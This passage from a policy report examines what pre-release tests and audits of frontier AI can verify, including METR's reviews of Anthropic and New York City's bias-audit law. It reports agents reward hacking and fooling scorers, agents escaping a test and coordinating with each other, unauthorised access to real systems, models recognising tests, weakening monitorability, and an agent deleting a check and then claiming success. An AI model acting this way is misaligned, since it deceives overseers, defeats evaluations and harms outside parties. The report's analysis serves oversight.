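Supporters reply that developers need one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) warns of a "patchwork of state regulations". Supporters can also fairly say that the federal rules would be stricter in some ways, since neither Illinois nor California requires an adequacy review. State attorneys general could request the IVOs' reports and sue developers that broke the federal law. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American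 AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan) makes a similar point about that draft and adds that it would have preserved product liability claims. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to pass general laws, protect children and set rules for the AI they buy.

These replies deal with enforcement better than with mistakes in the federal rules. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If a company below the thresholds learned to build a dangerous model cheaply, neither the Under Secretary nor a state could make it hire an auditor until Congress acted. The ASSURE Act's embedded evaluators would probably be unlawful, because the ban covers outside evaluation. SB 813 would probably survive, since it places no obligations on developers.

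Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. Illinois audits would then continue until federal compliance audits replaced them, and states could require adequacy reviews until the first licensed IVOs began work.

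## What a test before release can verify

Government officials, licensed auditors and developers' own staff would all judge a model's dangers largely by the same kind of test. Testers choose a harm, build tasks that stand in for it, get the model to perform as well as it can, score the results, compare the score with a threshold and write a report. An error at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look harmless, and some errors make a model look more capable than it is.

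### From a harm to a report

The choice of which harm to test for limits the rest of the test, because testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had a section on unintended communication between agents, probably because of the incident.

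Testers then need tasks, but they can't ask Larkfield's model to help make a real weapon. They write substitutes instead, which may measure a different skill. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model searches for a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. A high score may reflect skill at real break-ins or only at solving these puzzles.

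The tasks also have to be hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It needed more hard tasks, which take time to write. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure. A task must be solvable, too. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI describes misconfiguring a cybersecurity task so badly that no model could have solved it. If nobody had noticed, the model's failure would have looked like a lack of skill.

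Realistic tasks can be dangerous to run. In another cyber test, AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. The new controls make the tests safer but probably less like a real attack.

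Elicitation has to match the effort an attacker would make, which requires good access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, its raw written reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. The model also needs tools. techUK, a British trade association, summarises AISI's finding that models with search or code execution are increasingly useful for parts of biological design, so a test without those tools would understate the risk. Testers usually have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, whereas an attacker can keep trying for months.

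Many models complicate scoring by cheating to pass, for example by finding the answer online or exploiting a bug in the test software. Researchers call this reward hacking. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it, and AISI's staff now read the records of runs by hand before they publish scores for a model's abilities. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and proposes planting loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one.

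METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring rule can matter. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. R&D World reports three estimates from the same test:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours (95% interval from 13 to 11,400) |
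| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. If a law had set a danger threshold at 40 hours, the same model would have fallen below or far above it depending on how testers treated cheating.

Even if the score is sound, the threshold can be set badly. Larkfield might set its threshold at the average score of human experts on the same questions. If those experts were unusually good, the threshold would be too high, and a model that could already help a beginner might score below it.

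The developer often has a say in the evaluator's final report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, though METR signed off on the final text. In that summary, METR disclosed that it had relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. It had run only a few tests itself. A reader who saw only the phrase "independent, predeployment evaluation" would probably have expected METR to do more of its own testing.

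### Why a failure proves less than a success

If Larkfield's model solves one of the laboratory problems in its biological test, and testers rule out cheating, that single success shows that the model has the ability. If it fails every time, the testers have learned only that they did not find a way to make it succeed, and another team might have found one.

A public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, gives some idea of how often people fail to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records that 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, with 157,308 successful attempts between them. If a developer had picked five entrants at random, the chance that none of them had succeeded would have been roughly 22%. Professional testers would presumably do better, but a developer can't know in advance which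 ones will.

A test's result depends on the testers' time as well as their skill. The UK government reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. For the next generation of models, they needed several hours. The safeguards had improved, but a team that stopped after one hour would have missed the jailbreak.

### What 1,000 clean runs show

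By repeating a test, testers can put a number on "we found nothing". Suppose they run a model n times and it never fails, where a failure means doing something dangerous. Let p be the true share of runs that end in failure. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

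After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times, that rate would mean 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
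| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Testers would need 3 million clean runs to bring the figure down to 10, and somebody would have to score them all.

These bounds are optimistic because they assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testers often repeat a small set of tasks. If Larkfield's 1,000 runs are 25 tasks repeated 40 times each, and the model tends to respond to the same task in the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 1,000. With n = 25, the upper bound is 12%.

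Real use violates the assumption even more. Attackers search for a prompt that works and reuse it instead of choosing prompts at random. If they post it online, thousands of people can copy it the same day, so one weakness that the testers missed can cause thousands of failures.

Agents that work in teams can also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. The rate was still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tested its agents one at a time could accurately measure a low rate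 of cheating and still badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

### How far results carry over

Small changes in a test's setup can change scores substantially. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found some models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When Scale AI blocked one website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

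Test results also depend on the instructions a model receives. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published by the security firm Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instructions, so its averages are more reliable than its figures for any single model.

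Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions. Earlier reviews had found much less, with one study reporting it in 3.4% of successful runs and NIST in 0.3% of the logs it examined. The reviews did not all count the same thing, and newer models may cheat more. Still, a regulator who had relied on the earlier figures would have treated cheating as a minor problem.

Testers can also rank the same models differently. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), followed by Sol with 60 (12.6%) (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The seven-run gap could easily be due to chance, and the two bodies used different tasks, so the rankings could both be right.

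Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal describes one case in which an agent that was meant to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to developers.)

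Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so the result is useful to a company choosing between those two models. Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence because the scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each score is also an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would cheat far more often for a company whose work resembled that one scenario.

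A model that scores well on one harm may not score well on another. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than the leading models on cheating, but they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so results from before release may look better than their behaviour afterwards. During one exercise in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I think you're testing me", according to Fortune (2025), though this doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have acted worse. In a related study, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that frontier models can respond differently to people they identify as AI researchers, who are often the people doing the testing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep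 up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average.

Testers can sometimes tell whether a clean result is genuine by reading the model's written reasoning, but that evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which drew on AISI's pre-deployment tests, reported in December that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Unless testers find other ways to check, a clean result may deserve less confidence next year than it did last year.

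### What testers can't observe before release

A test result applies only to the version tested, so a law that requires testing before release has to specify which later changes need a new test. If the law covers only "new models", a company could avoid retesting by calling large changes updates.

Customers also connect models to other software. An employer might connect Larkfield's model to its payroll system, where a mistake that would only have produced a bad paragraph in the test could send money to the wrong account. Other customers write scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry. techUK notes that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing what AI can do, so a model may gain abilities after release that nobody could have measured beforehand.

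The harm also depends on people and institutions. A pharmacist who checks every dose will catch errors that a rushed clinic would pass on to patients. A model's advice on making a pathogen is less dangerous if the companies that sell DNA refuse suspicious orders. Testers can make assumptions about these conditions, but they can examine only the model.

Only records of real use show how often trouble arises. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a software check it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Testers could have invented a task like that before release, but they could only have guessed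 how often users would run into the problem.

### The claims a test can support

| Claim | What testers need to support it |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | One success, after ruling out cheating |
| It fails in less than a given share of runs on these tasks | Enough clean, independent runs |
| It cheats less than another model on this test | The same tasks and setup, and a gap too large to be chance |
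| Its safeguards held against these attackers | A record of the attackers' skills, access and time |
| It probably can't do this yet | Strong elicitation, and clear failure on something easier |

Claims that a model cannot do something need the most care. The best evidence comes from tasks that are easier than causing the harm. If a model with good tools and no safeguards cannot correct a simple laboratory procedure, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through a difficult one. METR made a claim of inability about Mythos 5, which it judged "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's own tasks had not found the upper limit of the model's abilities, so it also relied on the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic. That is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured limit.

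No test before release can show that a model is safe in general, so testers cannot honestly certify this even if a law requires it. Legislators could instead require a narrower statement. Larkfield's statement might record that six specialists spent 20 working days with a version of the model that had web access and no safeguards, that the model solved 3 of 40 laboratory problems, below the danger threshold of 20, and that nobody has tested a later version. An official could then see how hard the testers had tried, and a second team could repeat the work.

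## What an audit can verify

Larkfield's statement that its model solved 3 of 40 laboratory problems is useful to an official only if it is true. Larkfield wrote the statement itself, so a reader can't tell whether the specialists worked for 20 days or whether the company omitted a second test with a worse result. An auditor with access to Larkfield's records can check both. How much the auditor can establish depends on what the law requires and what the company lets the auditor see.

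### Three questions an audit may answer

Auditors may have to answer three different questions, and their answers become less certain as agreed criteria run out.

Auditors can be most confident when checking whether a company did what it said it would, because the company's own promise sets the standard. If a company promised a biological test before every major update, the auditor lists the updates and looks for a dated log of each test. Two auditors with the same records should agree, but they can miss a failure if they check only a sample. Suppose the company shipped 12 major updates in a year and skipped the test for one of them. An auditor who checks four updates at random has a one-in-three chance of finding the gap, while one who checks all 12 will find it unless somebody has faked a log.

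**Do the system's outcomes meet a set measure?** The auditor calculates a figure, such as the impact ratio in a bias audit. Everyone uses the same formula, but someone has to decide which records to include. If a fifth of the applicants to Larkfield's customers did not state their sex, two auditors could treat those applicants differently and get different ratios from the same data.

**Is the company's policy adequate?** An auditor has to judge whether 20 problems out of 40 is a sensible danger threshold, and there is no agreed way to decide that. This is hardest for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Developers publish scores on tests of whether models behave as intended, but a good score may only show that the model learned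 during training to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside investigators would currently do more good by producing new evidence than by checking companies' claims.

Her objection is strong against adequacy reviews but much weaker against compliance audits, because an auditor can check whether a test log exists without a science of AI risk.

### What different kinds of access allow

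An auditor who sees only a model's outputs is in much the same position as an outside tester. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 mainly through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Afterwards METR wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Outputs show how the model handled METR's tasks, but not what the company's own tests had found or what its staff were using the model for.

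An auditor with access to a model's **internals** can do more. For example, the auditor could train a copy of Larkfield's model on laboratory problems to see whether it has abilities that prompts alone did not bring out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This let it study the risk that AI agents working inside those companies would act against their developers' intentions. A tester with only the public product can say little about that risk.

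Auditors need access to a company's internal records and staff to find out what the company itself did. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access that its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and use its internal tools. Anthropic's reason, a common one for outside audits, is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work.

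*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications under this arrangement. Anthropic can still make METR redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

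### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell them apart:

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with limited non-public information | Much of what the company supplies | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
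| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Some of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Company systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | That the company has not mounted a serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that matters | Nothing important about the company's honesty | No |

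A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a finding, not how favorable the finding is. If a company received a damning report at AAL-2 and a glowing one at AAL-1, the damning report would be better evidence.

Higher levels also take longer. An auditor at AAL-3 has to find out whether a document from the company is genuine and complete, while one at AAL-1 can accept it as given. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for the research and trials that would make the top two levels possible.

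The proposal also has to protect companies' secrets. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive even for that. The auditor would have to trust the system's output, so somebody would need to audit that system too.

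### One claim at four levels

Suppose Larkfield announces, "We tested this model for weapons assistance before release and it fell below our threshold." Larkfield is claiming that it ran the test before release, that it tested the same version it released, that the questions measured help with weapons, and that it set the threshold before it knew the score.

Applied to this announcement, the four levels might work as follows:

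| Level | Evidence the auditor would need | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The test report, the published threshold, a sample of questions and answers, and written replies from the test leader | Whether Larkfield left out a worse result or tested a different version |
| AAL-2 | Full logs, dated drafts of the threshold, minutes of the release decision, staff interviews, and a repeat of the test without safeguards | Whether Larkfield hid other records |
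| AAL-3 | Records that the auditor extracts directly, including computing logs that would reveal an unreported test | Whether somebody altered the records or used machines the auditor doesn't know about |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-resistant records of all the relevant computing, matched to the tested and released versions | Whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether better testers would have got a higher score |

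Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would probably catch most ordinary failures. If Larkfield's draft framework set the threshold at 2 problems out of 40, the model solved 3, and a manager raised the threshold to 20 the next day, the announcement would be literally true. An auditor at AAL-1 would compare 3 with 20 and find nothing wrong, while an auditor at AAL-2 would see from the dates on the drafts that the threshold was raised after the test.

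The unknowns at AAL-4 also apply to every lower level. Better access makes it harder for Larkfield to mislead an auditor, but perhaps nobody at Larkfield knows how many problems a dangerous model would solve.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows how little an outside reviewer may be able to confirm. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which covered February to July 2026, dealt in part with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued from eight claims that the risk of catastrophe was low. It claimed, for example, that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that controls would probably prevent the worst harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also listed ways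 it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access, because Anthropic engaged them before announcing it. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes and did not alter its conclusions.

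The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

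METR agreed with Anthropic, but the most important point is that if a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance won't last as models improve. METR was already unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities using its own tasks.

METR had seen more evidence for its earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evidence included internal materials, written answers and staff interviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in March, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged this information adequate but found some of the reasoning weak and doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. Because access was voluntary, it could shrink,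 and seven months later METR was reviewing claims about more capable models with less evidence.

### What fuller access changed

METR published another review two weeks later, this time with far more access and on a different risk, that AI would speed up AI research itself. In its public report, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

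METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version of the risk report would reasonably have inferred a wider margin below that threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Fuller access gave METR a better figure but did not settle how worried anyone should be about it. Even people who saw the evidence were unsure what it meant, because much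 of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then check the evaluators' judgement, and companies would find it harder to benefit from hiring a friendly evaluator. She accepts that companies will need some redactions. The November assessment still fell well short of her ideal, because outsiders had to trust METR on the points where its judgement mattered most.

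### Carnegie Mellon's assurance procedure

METR had to judge Anthropic's argument without an agreed marking scheme. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University have drafted one that could help with ordinary AI systems. They call their procedure "assurance" because they want it to help organisations improve a system during development, and they associate audits with looking back at a system's results and finding fault.

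The assessor starts with a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews everyone with a stake in the system, including managers, developers, users and the people it affects. The interviews, along with data and test results, are used to score the system against a "maturity matrix", a list of good practices for both the work and its results. Finally, the assessor writes a report recommending improvements, using a template adapted from business accounting.

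At Larkfield, the developers might say that the hiring tool's score is only a rough guide and that recruiters should read every application. The recruiters might say they never open one that scores below 60. An auditor who only calculated selection rates would miss that misunderstanding.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a government agency's tool for allocating housing help. They also interviewed six people with experience in auditing, assurance or governance. They concluded that the procedure was usable in both organisations and could find problems specific to each system, and learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

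This evidence is encouraging but limited. The designers ran both trials themselves, and neither trial involved a frontier model. The six experts gave opinions on the procedure without carrying it out on a system. Nobody has yet shown that systems with high scores do less harm, and Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. Their matrix could help two auditors reach the same judgment about adequacy, but that judgment might be wrong.

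### What audits see that tests do not

A pre-release test can show that a safeguard works on the day of the test, but an auditor can check whether the company kept it running. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap in coverage that the company had not noticed at the time. It then revised its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks, according to a security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test of the model would not have revealed the gap, but an auditor might have found it by comparing the classifiers' records with the company's stated coverage.

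Audits can also uncover incidents, sometimes while the company is still preparing material for the auditor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that a contractor had accidentally left connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for METR, and that set contained the fourth case, from January.

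Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case itself, but might not have done so without preparing material for METR. An auditor's final report may not record that kind of benefit.

Auditors can also follow changes after release. If Larkfield gives its model a new tool in May, an auditor can check whether anyone considered how the tool affected the biological test and who approved the change. The auditor may not know whether the model has become more dangerous, but can report if nobody checked.

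### What an annual audit misses

An auditor who visits once a year may discover a failure long after the damage is done. Suppose one of Larkfield's safeguards stops working for a month. If the auditor checks the safeguard on one random day of the year, the chance of catching the failure is about 1 in 12. Reading the whole year's logs would improve the odds, but the auditor could still find out 11 months late. If Larkfield never logged the failure, the auditor might not find it at all.

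Brundage and colleagues would therefore have things that change faster checked more often. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, while software would continuously monitor settings that can change overnight. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Each finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse if those conditions changed. For example, an auditor might write that a finding about Larkfield's biological test holds only for the March version without web access. If Larkfield switched on web access in April, customers would know to stop relying on the finding.

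Incident reports can cover some of the time between audits. They matter even more in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires no audits. *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the law's approach. Companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and government bodies have powers to verify the companies' claims. This is meant to help legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait.

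Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to increase its supply of evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think much depends on early decisions about how detailed safety frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. The decision about detail may matter most for verification, because officials can check very little in a vague framework. Officials who see only incident reports also can't tell whether a year without any from Larkfield means that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported it.

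## What happened when audits of algorithms were required by law

Two laws have required audits of algorithms for long enough to show how companies respond. New York City has enforced yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since August 2023. Researchers have studied the New York audits closely, and most of their findings are discouraging.

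### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law places these duties on employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease their tools from vendors.

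The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's final rule, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers lease Larkfield's hiring tool. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and experience and qualifications 30% each. The second gives experience 40% and the score 30%. Only the first employer needs an audit, though both may reject many of the same people. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

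The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. Anyone else who can judge impartially may do the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that DCWP does not approve auditors.

The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require a comparison by age or disability. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

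### An impact ratio with no pass mark

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women:

impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

The employer's 0.6 is well below the usual warning level of 0.8, known as the "four-fifths" benchmark. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls that benchmark "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and requires no action on the result, so the employer could post its 0.6 and keep using the tool.

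Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so a lawyer could use the posted 0.6 against the employer in court. But federal pressure of this kind may be weakening. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking "disparate impact" law, which protects workers from practices that create unfair barriers for a group. Burrows used to chair the federal commission that enforces that law.

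Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the city's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1. The employer could lawfully post that ratio even if it interviewed only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them were men, which would make the selection rates 15% and 5% and the ratio between them 0.33.

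### Few employers posted anything

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about restaurants and warehouses.

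The missing reports don't prove that some 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may not know about the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, may be hiding an audit, or may have posted one where the students did not look. If a notice was missing, the employer may have emailed it to applicants. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

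Some employers were probably hiding bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Withholding a bad audit is rational under the law as written, because an employer would owe at most $547,500 for a year of daily violations, and only if the city detected them, while a discrimination suit could cost far more.

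Hidden audits would also explain why the posted results looked so good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that benchmark.

### What the posted audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

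In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios in 386, but much of the difference arises because they counted individual ratios rather than audits. If 2.3% of ratios are low and an audit contains 30 ratios, the chance that at least one is low is about 1 − 0.977^30, or 50%. This is only a rough guide because it treats the ratios as independent, which they are not. All the low ratios appeared when auditors broke the results down by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women.

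The larger problem was missing data. Some 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for most of them. The city forbids auditors to fill the gap by inferring people's race or sex, which avoids one source of error but leaves the gap open. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

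s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The posted ratio for women would be 0.9, which is their 45% selection rate divided by the men's 50%. If all 100 unknown applicants were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 72.5%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.45 to 1.45. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the worst case for every group, which is unlikely. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, it fell to 28%.

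Audits often left out small groups. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because one extra hire can change the ratio a lot for a group of ten. Native Americans and Pacific Islanders were omitted most often, so the audits provide the least information about some of the people with the most reason to worry about bias.

The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, so the tool would have looked fair however it treated real people. DCWP had set no requirements for test data, to leave room for "development of best practices in this rapidly developing field".

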